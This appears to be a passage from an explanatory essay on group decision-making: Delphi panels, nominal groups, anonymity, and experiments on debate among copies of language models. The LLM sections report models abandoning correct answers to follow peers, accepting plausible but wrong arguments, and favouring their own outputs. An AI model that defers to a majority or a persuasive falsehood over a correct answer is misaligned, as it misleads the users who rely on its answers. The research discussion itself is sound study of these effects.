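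The test problems exploited known weaknesses in human reasoning. One involved "explaining away". A wet lawn makes it more likely both that the sprinkler was on and that it rained, but learning that it rained should return the probability that the sprinkler was on to its original level. People tend to adjust too little. Korb and colleagues assigned 256 people to work either in BARD teams of about five active members or alone with ordinary office software and some training in pen-and-paper methods. Markers gave points for right answers and for specific observations in the written justification.

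| Problem | Individuals, mean score | BARD teams, mean score | Points available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 3.5 | 7.4 | 13 |
| Kernel error, part 1 | 4.1 | 8.4 | 18 |
| Kernel error, part 2 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 16 |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 22 |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 16 |

The differences equal 1.4 to 2.2 times the standard deviation of the individuals' scores, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. But besides having colleagues, the teams had different software, training and report templates. Korb and colleagues did not run teams with ordinary office software, so they could not separate the effect of discussion from the effects of these other differences. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people using the software alone beat a control group by 0.8 standard deviations. In another, people who saw network diagrams attributed to teammates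 improved on their own first diagrams, though some of the improvement could have come from trying again.

Teams could also have scored higher even if no member changed another's mind. Each team submitted one report, which its facilitator either chose from the members' reports or assembled from them. Five people are likely to think of more of the observations on the marking list than one person, and a good editor can include them all.

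### When one correct member can persuade the rest

Whether a reason helps depends partly on whether its readers can tell that it is right. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but once someone suggests 83 and 97, anyone can multiply them and check. Psychologists call this kind of problem demonstrable. By contrast, a student who knows how many telephones Africa had in 1965 can only assert the figure.

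Laughlin and Ellis developed this idea in 1986 in experiments with mathematical problems. As Gürçay and colleagues summarise it, a group can perform as well as possible if its experts can clearly demonstrate their expertise to the others. Trouche, Sander and Mercier argued in 2014 that arguments, more than confidence, explain why groups do well on reasoning problems.

Demonstrability can matter far more than pooling. Suppose five members answer independently, each with probability *p* of being right. If one correct member is always enough to persuade the rest, the group fails only when all five are wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. If it takes two correct members to persuade the rest, the group fails when fewer than two are right.

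| Each member's chance of being right | Majority vote | Two correct members are enough | One correct member is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8% | 26.3% | 67.2% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 66.3% | 92.2% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 91.3% | 99.0% |

The most interesting rows are the first two, where voting makes the results worse but a persuasive minority improves them a lot. The counting model of debate does not allow for this kind of persuasion.

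Almanac questions are at the other extreme. In Gürçay and colleagues' experiment, the most accurate person in each group usually changed their estimate less than the others, and the least accurate changed more. Yet on all 16 questions, the group's second estimate was less accurate than the best first estimate among its members. This is a hard test, since the best first estimate can only be identified with an answer key, but the result fits a task where the best-informed person can't prove that their answer is the best.

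### GPT-4o with and without its peers' reasoning

Researchers can give a language model the same question under several conditions, which is impossible with people because they remember earlier attempts. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, used this to separate the effects of trying again, seeing answers and seeing rationales.

Five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. The copies had identical prompts and a temperature of zero, but they disagreed on 1,048 questions. For 1,040 of these, each copy then answered again separately under three conditions, starting from the same first answer each time. In the first, it reconsidered without seeing its peers' responses (self-revision). In the second, it saw their answers, and in the third, it saw their answers and rationales.

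| | First round | Self-revision | Peers' answers | Peers' answers and rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies that changed their answer, disputed questions | – | 36.98% | 46.85% | 50.56% |
| Accuracy of individual copies, disputed questions | 36.88% | 42.17% | 44.48% | 45.87% |
| Accuracy of the vote, all 4,900 questions | 76.22% | 77.35% | 77.18% | 77.35% |
| Tokens per question, all 4,900 questions | 3,500 | 4,469 | 4,522 | 7,019 |

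Copies changed their answers 2,436 times after seeing peers' answers. Most of these changes did not require peers, since in 55% of cases the same copy also changed its answer in self-revision, though not always to the same new answer.

Hao and colleagues therefore count a copy as conforming only if it keeps its answer when reconsidering alone but switches to a peer's answer after seeing what the peers chose. A copy kept its answer when reconsidering alone in 3,277 cases, and in 960 of these (29.3%) it conformed. In another 487, it kept its answer after seeing only the peers' answers but switched to a peer's answer when it saw rationales.

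The share of copies that changed their answers alone, 37%, is high partly because the copies had already disagreed on these questions. The wording of the request also affects how often answers change. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

Switching to a peer's answer did not always make a copy more accurate.

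| What it took to change the copy's answer | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Seeing peers' rationales as well | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Reconsidering alone produced a net gain of 275 right answers, and seeing peers' answers added another 54. Among the copies that changed their answer only when shown a rationale, slightly more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, although that difference could be chance. Average accuracy could still rise, from 44.48% with answers alone to 45.87% with rationales, because rationales also affected copies that would have changed their answers anyway.

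A fairer test of the copies' judgment is to compare how often they switched when switching would help and when it would hurt. Hao and colleagues did this for copies that were right at first and copies that were wrong but had at least one correct peer, adjusting for how many peers had backed each copy's original answer. After seeing bare answers, about 24% of the right copies switched to a wrong answer and 33% of the wrong copies switched to the right one. With rationales, the rates were 32% and 40%. Rationales made the copies easier to persuade but not noticeably better at choosing what to believe, since the gap in favour of right answers was eight or nine points in both conditions.

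### Why the vote stood still

A single copy was right 75.13% of the time. Voting on the first answers added about 1.1 percentage points (V − A), and self-revision added another 1.1 (S − V). Exchanging answers and rationales added 0.00 points beyond self-revision (D − S), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.59 to +0.59, and used 57% more tokens. With the same number of tokens, a developer could have collected ten independent answers.

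On the disputed questions, the copies gave about 190 more right answers after reading rationales than after self-revision, but the number of correct votes was the same, because 107 votes were correct only after reading rationales and another 107 were correct only after self-revision.

Hao and colleagues ran only one round of exchange between copies of one model, so the zero may not hold for longer debates or groups of different models. Corrections were at least as common as new mistakes in all eight combinations of model and test that they tried, but outside the main experiment the figures were too uncertain to show that corrections were more common. The models also differed in stability. When they reconsidered disputed MMLU-Pro questions alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

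### How many peers have to be right

If reasons worked as they do on problems whose answers can be demonstrated, one correct peer would often be enough. To see how much support a right answer needs, Hao and colleagues used the answer key to build groups of four peers with a known number of correct answers. They tested GPT-4o on 250 cases for each number of correct peers.

| Correct peers out of four | GPT-4o's accuracy |
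|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| One | 14.0% |
| Two | 61.2% |
| Three | 89.2% |

A wrong majority of three to one stayed in place between the first two rows, so the 8.4-point gain comes from making the right answer available at all. The 47.2-point jump came with the second correct peer, which also broke up the majority. GPT-4o thus behaved much more as if it were counting answers than checking a proof. The experiment varied the number of correct peers but not the quality of their arguments, so it does not rule out that an especially clear proof from a lone peer would have done better.

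In the real debates, there were 1,811 cases in which a copy was wrong and kept its answer when reconsidering alone. The copy had no correct peer in 49% of these cases and a correct majority among its peers in only 11%. When all the peers were wrong, the copy had no right answer to adopt from them, whether or not they gave reasons.

### Wrong answers with plausible reasoning

A rationale can mislead as well as inform. Hao and colleagues measured how much its content matters when the answer is wrong. They told a model that it had previously given the right answer, then showed it a wrong answer from one peer. The peer either stated the answer, asserted that it was correct, added text that looked like reasoning but did not address the problem, or gave a plausible but wrong argument about the question. GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, wrote these wrong arguments. The table shows how often each model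 adopted the wrong answer, over 500 cases per condition.

| What the peer provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Compared with a bare assertion, empty reasoning led GPT-4o to adopt the wrong answer 13.4 points more often and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to adopt it 12 points less often. The appearance of an argument may have been enough to sway GPT-4o. All three models were more likely to accept a specific wrong argument than generic text, but the specific arguments were also about 100 tokens longer, so length may account for some of the difference.

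These percentages are far higher than they would be in an ordinary debate because Hao and colleagues picked questions on which GPT-4o seemed to have abandoned right answers after reading its peers' reasoning. That choice also makes GPT-4o look worse than the other two models. In a separate test on 14,055 cases in which a model with the right answer faced three wrong peers, Qwen3-Plus gave up its answer only about two percentage points less often than GPT-4o.

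None of the four conditions gives a model that is wrong a sound argument from a peer that is right. The experiment therefore shows that bad arguments persuade the model, but not whether good ones persuade it more often. A model that accepted 87% of plausible wrong arguments and 99% of correct ones would still gain something from reading them. If it accepted both equally often, any gain would depend only on how often its peers were right. Judged debate depends even more on correct arguments being more persuasive than wrong ones.

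### Telling models to resist

Because models give in to bad arguments, a developer might tell them to think independently. Hao and colleagues first trained a statistical model to predict, from the first round alone, which copies would switch to a peer's answer. Given one copy that switched and one that did not, it rated the one that switched as more likely to switch about 80% of the time. For harmful switches, from right to wrong, the figure was 66%. Guessing would give 50% in both cases.

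The 20% of copies most likely to switch answers then received a prompt that encouraged independence. Switches from right to wrong answers fell by 1.4 percentage points, but switches from wrong to right fell by 2.1, and switches from one wrong answer to another fell by 5.5. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The same kind of prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points when the researchers used the answer key to apply it only to copies that had started with the right answer and were at high risk of abandoning it. Any instruction to keep their answers would help these copies, because they had all started out right. A developer without an answer key cannot identify them, and first-round confidence was little help because it differed only modestly between right and wrong answers.

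### Where reasons should help

Reasons are most likely to improve a group's answer when somebody in the group is right and the others can check the argument more easily than they could have found it. Examples include mathematics problems with short proofs, logic puzzles, and tracing a bug to a particular line of code. Reasons can also help when members know different things, even if nobody can prove anything. In *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, Wright and Rowe (2011) conclude that changes of opinion after deliberation are most likely to be appropriate in groups with varied members.

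Copies of one model have no private facts to share, so they can use only the first route. Groups of different models may be able to use both, and in Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' jar problem, discussion added to the gain from numbers alone.

Few studies directly test the role of demonstrability. Dalkey's students answered only almanac questions, which are hard to check by argument, while Hao and colleagues used multiple-choice tests that mix easily checked questions with hard-to-check ones. A better test would sort questions in advance by how easily someone who is wrong can verify a correct argument. Some groups would then exchange only answers, some would exchange answers with rationales, and other agents would revise alone with the same number of tokens. If demonstrability is what matters, exchanging rationales should make the vote more accurate on the easily checked questions and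 have little effect on the rest.

Hao and colleagues recommend debate mainly where someone can verify answers independently, but an automatic check can make debate unnecessary. If a program can test whether a proposed solution works, a developer can run it on the five initial answers and keep one that passes. The group then succeeds whenever at least one copy is right, which is the case shown in the last column of the earlier table. Rationales are more useful on problems where no such program exists but a careful reader can still find the flaw in an argument.

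## Hiding who said what

A panellist who reads someone else's answer and reasons may also learn who gave them and how many others agree. Either fact can change the panellist's mind, regardless of how good the argument is. Delphi keeps answers anonymous, but the summary it sends out each round still shows where most of the panel stands.

### Two kinds of influence

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a participant and a group of actors had to say which of several lines matched another in length. The right answer was easy to see, but some participants went along with the actors' wrong answer. Dalkey cited these experiments as dramatic evidence that group pressure distorts individual judgment.

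In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished normative influence, where people go along with a group to meet its expectations, from informational influence, where they treat the group's answers as evidence about the truth. In a line-matching experiment, a participant who names the wrong line to avoid ridicule is under normative influence, while one who starts to doubt their own eyesight is under informational influence. Either kind can come from a particular person or from the number of people who agree.

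| | Normative | Informational |
|---|---|---|
| A particular person | Agreeing with the boss to stay on good terms | Trusting an astronomer's estimate of Jupiter's diameter |
| The majority | Agreeing so as not to be the only dissenter | Assuming that nine people are more likely to be right than one |

Anonymity mainly affects the first row. Panellists can't defer to the boss if they don't know which answer is the boss's, but they also can't tell which estimate came from the astronomer. Seaver (1978) made this objection to Delphi in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, arguing that the source of a judgment is potentially important information. In the second row, anonymity makes dissent less embarrassing, but a lone dissenter can still see that everyone else disagrees.

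### Questionnaires against meetings

In the RAND comparison, questionnaires beat meetings on 13 questions and lost on 7, which is weak evidence by itself. If the two methods were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 26% of the time. Dalkey acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant but gave it more weight because other experiments had results in the same direction.

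One of these was the experiment in which people saw the group's figures and then talked in groups of two or three. The instructions warned them about the known hazards of discussion. After the discussion, the group's median was better than in the first round on eleven questions and worse on nine, a smaller net gain than the figures alone had produced. Seaver considered this very weak support for Delphi, given the small difference and the flaws in the design. For example, the discussion always came last, so its effect cannot be separated from the effect of making a third attempt.

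Campbell's forecasting study produced a much clearer result. The Delphi groups forecast 13 of 16 economic indices more accurately than the groups that could work however they liked, which did better on 2. If the forecasts were independent, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. They probably weren't independent, because indices of one economy tend to move together and the same few groups made all the forecasts.

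None of these experiments isolates the effect of anonymity. RAND's questionnaires hid people's names, but they also replaced most of the talking with writing and used the median answer instead of a negotiated one. Campbell did not specify what the other groups should do, so any of several differences could explain Delphi's advantage.

Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, describe a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright in which five studies found Delphi more accurate than unstructured discussion, one found it less accurate and two found no difference. After Graefe and Armstrong excluded two papers that had not measured accuracy on numerical estimates, three studies favored Delphi, one favored discussion and two found no difference.

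### Accuracy and satisfaction in nominal groups

In 1973, Gustafson and colleagues asked people to estimate the odds that someone of a given height or weight was a man rather than a woman, and measured how far each group's estimate was from the true odds. Nominal groups, which meet face to face, were the most accurate, and Delphi groups, which don't meet, were the least. This suggests that face-to-face contact isn't the main problem with meetings. According to Boje and Murnighan, people's second estimates, made after seeing the others' answers, were no better than their first and sometimes worse.

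According to Seaver, the experiment also compared nominal groups with groups that talked before making any estimates. Both kinds of group ended with private estimates, so they differed only in whether members had committed to an answer before the discussion. The nominal groups did better, which suggests that writing down an estimate first helps even when everyone knows who said what.

The size of these differences depends on how the experimenter measures error. Fischer, who ran a similar comparison in 1975, pointed out that large differences in odds can be small differences in probability. For example, odds of 50 to 1 and 100 to 1 correspond to probabilities of 98% and 99%. When Fischer asked people for probabilities about students' college grades, the methods performed almost equally well. Another 1975 study, by Gough, found that nominal groups did better, but by a margin that Seaver considered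 too small to support Gough's conclusions.

Van de Ven and Delbecq's 1974 experiment, which advocates of nominal groups often cite, measured how many ideas groups produced and how satisfied their members were. Nominal and Delphi groups both produced more ideas than ordinary meetings, and members of nominal groups were the most satisfied. These results are useful for planning a brainstorming session, but the experiment did not measure accuracy, so they are not evidence about which kind of group gives better estimates.

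The students in Boje and Murnighan's study rated the nominal technique highest for effectiveness, satisfaction and freedom to take part, and rated Delphi only slightly above working alone. Yet the nominal groups made the largest errors. Much of the difference in error was there before anyone had spoken, so discussion did not cause all of it. The table shows how far the average estimate was above the correct answer, in standard deviations, across all four problems.

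| | First estimate | Second estimate | Third estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal groups | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Delphi groups | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Working alone | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

The nominal groups began with the worst estimates and ended about where they had started, while the anonymous Delphi groups moved further from the truth. Over- and underestimates can cancel out in these averages, and the differences between individual cells could be due to chance. Still, the figures are not evidence that talking face to face did more harm than exchanging anonymous notes.

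The notes also carried signs of status. In both kinds of group, students tried to influence the others by claiming relevant expertise, such as having taken an astronomy course or handled money in a bank. Removing the names but copying the reasons word for word, as Boje and Murnighan did, still passes these claims on.

Graefe and Armstrong later compared four methods with 227 students in 44 groups, most of them with four to six members. Each group estimated ten percentages using one of the methods: an ordinary meeting, a nominal group, Delphi or a prediction market, in which people trade contracts whose price represents the group's estimate. None of the eight experts whom the researchers had asked to predict the ranking expected meetings to beat any of the other methods.

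Overall, the four methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi beat meetings on two questions and matched them on eight, while prediction markets did worse than meetings on three and better on none. Delphi was also more accurate than combining people's first estimates, but nominal groups improved little on that baseline. Delphi's gain over the baseline is D − V in the earlier notation, so it includes any benefit from reconsidering as well as from the exchange.

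Students again preferred talking in person. Graefe and Armstrong expected little social pressure in their groups because the members had no hierarchy. Staff meeting with their manager would face more pressure, and these experiments with students do not show how much anonymity would help them.

A private final vote does not fully protect members of a nominal group from being influenced by what they have just heard. *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity* (Burton, 1987) reports that even slight negativity can significantly influence the vote.

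### Adding names, talk and consensus step by step

Seaver's own experiment came closer to showing which part of a meeting matters. Ten groups of four people who knew each other answered two-option questions and gave the probability that their choice was right. Each group answered a different set of 20 questions under each of five conditions. One condition allowed no exchange, and the other four allowed progressively more contact.

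In the Delphi condition, members saw the four probabilities without names, along with any written comments, and revised twice. In Seaver's "MIX" condition, members announced their own probabilities and could give reasons aloud, but could not discuss them. Nominal groups added open discussion, and consensus groups also had to agree on an answer.

Seaver scored the average of each group's probabilities with a rule that gives 0.5 to someone who always says 50% and 1 to someone who is always certain and right. Before any exchange, the average score was 0.562.

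| Condition | Score after exchange | Members who switched answers | Reduction in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi (no names) | 0.573 | 20.4% | 25% |
| Names and spoken reasons | 0.565 | 17.3% | 26% |
| Nominal group | 0.599 | 20.1% | 27% |
| Consensus | 0.572 | 23.0% | 53% |

Scores did not differ significantly between the four kinds of exchange, and exchange had no significant overall effect on them. Revealing names did not noticeably increase switching or convergence. Requiring consensus roughly doubled convergence without improving scores. With only ten groups, Seaver could have missed a modest effect. The Delphi condition also differed from the next one not only in hiding names but in using writing and adding a round.

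Exchange made the groups overconfident. In a second session, members answered questions about percentages by giving a probability distribution over the possible values, and Seaver averaged the four members' distributions. The truth fell in the middle half of the average distribution 52.4% of the time before any exchange, close to the ideal of 50%, but only 34.4% of the time afterwards. The share of true values in the most extreme 2% of the distribution rose from 5.0% to 16.1%.

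When asked which method they would choose for a real decision, 20 of the 40 participants chose nominal groups, 19 chose discussion to consensus, one chose announcing estimates with reasons, and none chose Delphi. Popularity did not predict accuracy here, but an organiser may still have good reasons to respect these preferences, since people who dislike a procedure may reject its result.

### The majority's pull

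Bolger and Wright argue that Delphi reduces social pressure but doesn't remove it. Panellists still feel normative and informational pressure towards consensus, which can make the result less accurate when a minority is right. Helmer's rule that panellists with outlying answers must justify them is an obvious source of normative pressure, because it makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, even when answers are anonymous.

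In Seaver's data, people were much more likely to switch answers when they were outnumbered. When a group split three to one on a two-option question, the lone dissenter switched 47.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for members of the majority. In evenly split groups, the rate was 31.9%. These figures combine all four kinds of exchange, and some dissenters would have changed their minds if asked again alone. But the overall switching rate was about the same with and without names, so hiding names gave little protection against following the majority.

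*An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007), a large clinical study, found a similar pattern. In England, 346 family doctors and mental health professionals rated psychological and drug treatments for conditions such as chronic back pain. They rated 64 scenarios from 1 to 9, saw how their group's ratings were distributed, and rated the scenarios again privately. Sixteen groups met to discuss the scenarios before the second rating, and four worked entirely by post.

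A rating's distance from the group's median best predicted how far people changed it. For every point of distance, they moved it about 0.3 points towards the median. Working by post instead of meeting changed the average shift in favour of treatment by only 0.15 points.

Profession had smaller effects. For instance, after seeing their group's ratings, mental health professionals lowered their own ratings of one form of brief psychotherapy by 0.21 points, while the family doctors' ratings did not change. The study recorded who changed their minds but not whom they were following, so it can't show whether doctors deferred to specialists.

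Part of the movement towards the median would probably have happened without feedback, because an unusually high or low rating tends to be less extreme the second time. The ratings also had no correct answers to compare them with, so the study cannot show whether the majority's influence helped or harmed accuracy.

A Delphi panel improves when members who are further from the truth move more than those who are closer, as in Dalkey's account of holdouts and swingers. Bolger and Wright therefore suggest feeding back detailed reasoning, so that panellists have more than the size of the majority to judge by. They don't recommend making people more resistant to each other, because in experiments where one person advises another, the recipient usually gives their own opinion too much weight.

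### Removing "self" and "peer" labels

Language models allow a more direct test, because an experimenter can change the label on a response without changing its text. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) did this in *When Identity Skews Debate*, using groups of five copies of a model. Each copy read its own most recent response and one peer's. The standard prompt labeled one as the copy's own opinion and the other as another agent's. The anonymous prompt labeled both as opinions from agents and put them in random order.

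The researchers looked at cases where a copy and its peer had given different answers. They defined two rates:

- Conformity is the share of these cases in which the copy adopts its peer's answer.
- Obstinacy is the share in which it repeats its own.

The two rates can add up to less than 100% because a copy may choose a third answer. Conformity has a broader meaning here than in Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o experiment, because it includes switches the copy would have made if just asked again.

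One appendix gives an example of conformity. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B had correctly attributed a baby's persistent diarrhoea to a temporary shortage of the enzyme that digests lactose, while its peer had chosen fructose intolerance. In the standard version, the copy repeated its argument for the right answer, mentioned its peer's opinion and then switched to the peer's answer. In the anonymous version, it kept its correct answer.

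A gap between conformity and obstinacy does not by itself show deference. A copy may switch because it already thought the peer's answer more likely. To separate these causes, Choi and colleagues extended the counting model from their earlier work, *Debate or Vote*. Suppose a copy begins with a count of b₁ for its own answer and b₂ for its peer's. Reading the two responses adds a weight of w₁ to its own answer and w₂ to its peer's, which brings the total count for all answers to T. Then

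conformity − obstinacy = [(b₂ − b₁) + (w₂ − w₁)] / T

The first bracket is the belief difference, and the second is the effect of identity. If a copy starts with counts of 3 for its own answer and 2 for its peer's, then adds 1 to its own and 4 to its peer's, the counts become 4 and 6. It then adopts the peer's answer 60% of the time and keeps its own 40% of the time, a gap of 0.20, even though it began by favouring its own answer. If it instead adds 2.5 to each, it adopts the peer's answer 45% of the time and keeps its own 55% of the time, a gap of −0.10. Choi and colleagues call the difference between the two gaps, 0.30, the Identity Bias Coefficient.

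Among identical copies, the belief difference should average zero, because a copy and its peer are equally likely to hold the more plausible answer. The gap without labels should therefore be close to zero. The table shows the gap with labels, then without them, on graduate-level science (GPQA), professional medicine (part of the multiple-choice test MMLU), choosing likely continuations of a passage (HellaSwag) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

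| Model | Science | Medicine | Passages | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.124 → 0.026 | 0.151 → −0.157 | 0.261 → 0.009 | 0.169 → 0.089 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.005 → −0.082 | −0.082 → −0.067 | 0.036 → −0.064 | −0.302 → −0.157 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.392 → 0.061 | 0.435 → 0.027 | 0.507 → −0.032 | 0.124 → −0.096 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.298 → 0.036 | 0.608 → 0.024 | 0.392 → 0.081 | 0.036 → −0.054 |
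| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.040 → −0.036 | 0.236 → 0.036 | 0.180 → −0.069 | 0.190 → 0.111 |

In 18 of the 20 cases, labels moved the models towards the peer's answer. The largest effect was for Qwen2.5-32B on medicine, where removing the labels lowered conformity from 80.0% to 51.2% and raised obstinacy from 19.2% to 48.8%. Mistral was the exception, favouring its own answers in mathematics when they were labelled.

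The small changes in the table are less convincing. When the copies are identical and the responses are unlabeled, a copy has no way to identify its own response, so a remaining gap as large as −0.157 is probably due to chance. The drops of 0.2 to 0.6 for the Qwen models are harder to attribute to chance.

The labels may not account for all of those drops, because the two prompts differed in other ways. The standard prompt always put the copy's own answer first and the peer's last, so a model that favours the last response it reads would look deferential. It also asked the copy to consider "these agents' opinions" right after showing only the peer's, which could encourage switching. An experiment that changed only the labels, keeping the order and instructions fixed, would separate their effect from that of the other differences.

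The coefficient grew in the second round of debate, so the effect of labels does not seem to fade as copies revise more. Giving the copies different roles, such as doctor and programmer, reduced the coefficient but not to zero. For Qwen2.5-32B on medicine, it fell from 0.584 to 0.390.

The majority still influences a copy when labels are removed, as it does in Delphi despite anonymity. If every response has the same weight w, and a copy has d peers that disagree with it and a that agree, the second bracket in the formula becomes (d − a − 1)w. When no peers agree with the copy, this is zero with one dissenting peer and 3w with four. In the second case, four of the five responses still match, even though the copy can't identify its own.

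### Less deference, about the same accuracy

Accuracy changed little when Choi and colleagues removed the labels showing who said what. They tested both Qwen models and GPT-OSS-20B on all four sets of questions. Their counting model predicts this result, because a copy's expected accuracy is the same no matter how much weight it gives its own answer relative to an equally accurate peer's.

Choi and colleagues nevertheless argue that removing labels makes debate more trustworthy. They measured how often a wrong peer led a copy to give up a right answer (subversion) and how often a right peer led it to replace a wrong one (correction). For Qwen2.5-32B on the medicine test, removing labels reduced subversion by 64.3% and correction by 14.9%. Subversion also fell by a larger percentage than correction in most other combinations of model and test.

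These are relative reductions, which can be misleading. Suppose correction falls from 80% to 60% and subversion from 40% to 20%. Correction drops by a quarter and subversion by half, but both drop by 20 percentage points. Among identical copies, a right copy is paired with a wrong peer as often as a wrong copy is paired with a right one, so the two changes cancel out and accuracy stays the same.

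This probably doesn't explain the whole result for Qwen2.5-32B. Its two drops would cancel out only if the subversion rate had started at less than a quarter of the correction rate, which is unlikely for a model that adopted its peer's answer 80% of the time. Its copies may have gained some right answers, but only in cases where exactly one of the two was right, and these have little effect on overall accuracy if copies rarely disagree.

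Labels can also help a model keep a right answer. Choi and colleagues examined five science questions on which a copy of Llama kept its right answer in the standard debate but lost it in the anonymous one. In four of them, the copy gave all responses equal weight and chose a wrong answer. In the fifth, it reasoned at length but never stated a final answer. The researchers picked these cases because anonymity had failed, so the cases don't show how often this happens. Hiding a model's earlier answer altogether goes further than removing its label, and in Ni and Zou's experiment it made one Qwen model adopt a wrong majority's answer far more often.

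Identity is worth revealing when it indicates competence. To test whether anonymity stops copies of a model from learning from an expert, Choi and colleagues gave one copy of Qwen2.5-7B the role of a doctor and another the role of a general assistant. With identity labels, the other copies adopted the doctor's answer 52.2% of the time and the assistant's 64.3% of the time. Without labels, both rates fell by a third.

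The test had no real expert, though, because the "doctor" and the assistant were the same model and each scored about 80% on the medical questions. The sample may also have been tiny, since the reported rates match 12 out of 23 and 9 out of 14. A panel with one much stronger model would better test Seaver's objection that anonymity hides useful information.

### Recognising one's own style

A model might still recognise its own writing after the labels are removed. Choi and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng titled *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. If models do this in debate, removing labels would leave some favouritism towards their own answers.

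Debates between identical copies of a model can't show whether the model recognises its own answers. Every answer comes from the same model, so a copy that recognises its own style will also recognise it in its peer's answer. The near-zero gaps in the anonymous debates are therefore not evidence that models fail to recognise themselves. Assigning roles to the copies doesn't solve this, because the underlying model is the same.

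In groups of different models, style could identify the author even when names are hidden. An experimenter could test for this by swapping the labels, so that a model sees its peer's response marked as its own and its own marked as the peer's. If the model's preference switches with the labels, it is responding to the stated authorship. If it keeps favouring the text it wrote, it may be recognising its own style, or it may find the same argument convincing again. Having a third model rewrite both responses in the same style, without changing their reasoning, would help distinguish these two explanations.

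## Mixing different judges and using their confidence

An exchange can add information only if members know different things, as the engineer and the economist on a forecasting panel do. Even then, it helps only if the better-informed members change their answers less than the others, as Dalkey's holdouts did compared with his swingers.

The requirement is stricter when members choose between fixed answers and most of them start out right. If 75% start out right, they outnumber the wrong members three to one. For accuracy to improve, a wrong member must therefore be more than three times as likely to switch to the right answer as a right member is to abandon it. Stated confidence could help, but only if members who know more are also more confident.

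### Group size and variety of reasons

Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, studied when people change their minds for the better. They first asked 30 people ten yes-or-no questions about the near future, such as whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory, and collected three reasons for each answer. Another 252 people then answered the same questions, giving a reason and a confidence rating. Each then read a selection of the first group's answers and reasons and could revise their own responses.

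This design lets one participant stand in for a whole Delphi panel. The researchers estimate that comparing two group sizes takes 120 participants this way and 840 with real panels. The experiment compared five sizes, from 7 to 19 members including the participant. In half the conditions, all the answers on one side came with versions of the same reason, and in the other half they came with three different reasons. The share of answers that contradicted the participant's own was always two thirds.

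People changed fewer answers in groups of 10 than in groups of 7, then more again as the groups grew to 19. Bolger and colleagues had expected changes to become more common as groups grew, and perhaps then less common. They speculate that people weigh the arguments in a small group, are overloaded in a medium one and follow the majority in a large one, but they did not test this. The effect was also small, and even in the conditions with the most changes, people revised only slightly more than one answer in ten.

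Neither group size nor the variety of reasons affected how much people's accuracy improved. About as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so there was no net gain. Since more than half of the first answers were right, this means that people who were wrong changed their minds at a higher rate.

The design made a gain harder to achieve than on a real panel. The majority always disagreed with the participant, so it was wrong whenever the participant was right. Most participants began with the right answer on eight of the ten questions, so a real panel would have shown most of them a majority that supported that answer. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether people can recognise good reasons than of whether Delphi feedback works.

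Participants' confidence in their first answers did not predict who should have changed them, and less confident participants were no more likely to change theirs. Average confidence was about 77%. Participants never saw anyone else's rating, so the experiment did not test whether sharing confidence would have helped.

### Feedback from patients and professionals

A Delphi organiser with a mixed panel can show members the ratings from their own group or from every group. Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, compared the two in surveys about bowel cancer surgery, breast reconstruction and oesophageal cancer surgery. Patients and health professionals rated from 1 to 9 how essential it was to measure each outcome or discuss each topic with patients. Before the second round, the researchers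 randomly assigned each person to see either their own group's ratings or both groups' ratings, shown separately.

A group kept an item on its list if at least 70% of its members rated it 7 or higher and fewer than 15% rated it 3 or lower. The table gives the share of items on which patients and professionals made the same decision after the second round.

| Survey | Saw own group's ratings | Saw both groups' ratings |
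|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer surgery | 65% | 74% |
| Breast reconstruction | 82% | 94% |
| Oesophageal cancer surgery | 65% | 78% |

The third comparison is less exact because the people who saw both groups' ratings also had a longer list of items to rate. But in all three surveys, seeing both sets of ratings also reduced the spread of scores more.

Most people re-rated about half of the items whether they saw both groups' ratings or only their own group's, so the feedback seems to have affected the direction of their changes more than the number. For example, patients initially rated "passing blood" 7 on average, and professionals rated it 5. In the second round, 79% of the patients who had seen only other patients' ratings called it essential, compared with 55% of those who had also seen the professionals' ratings.

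Seeing the other group's ratings sometimes moved people away from that group's view. Professionals rated the number of lymph nodes removed more highly than patients did, yet 56% of patients who saw the professionals' ratings called it essential, compared with 74% of patients who did not see them.

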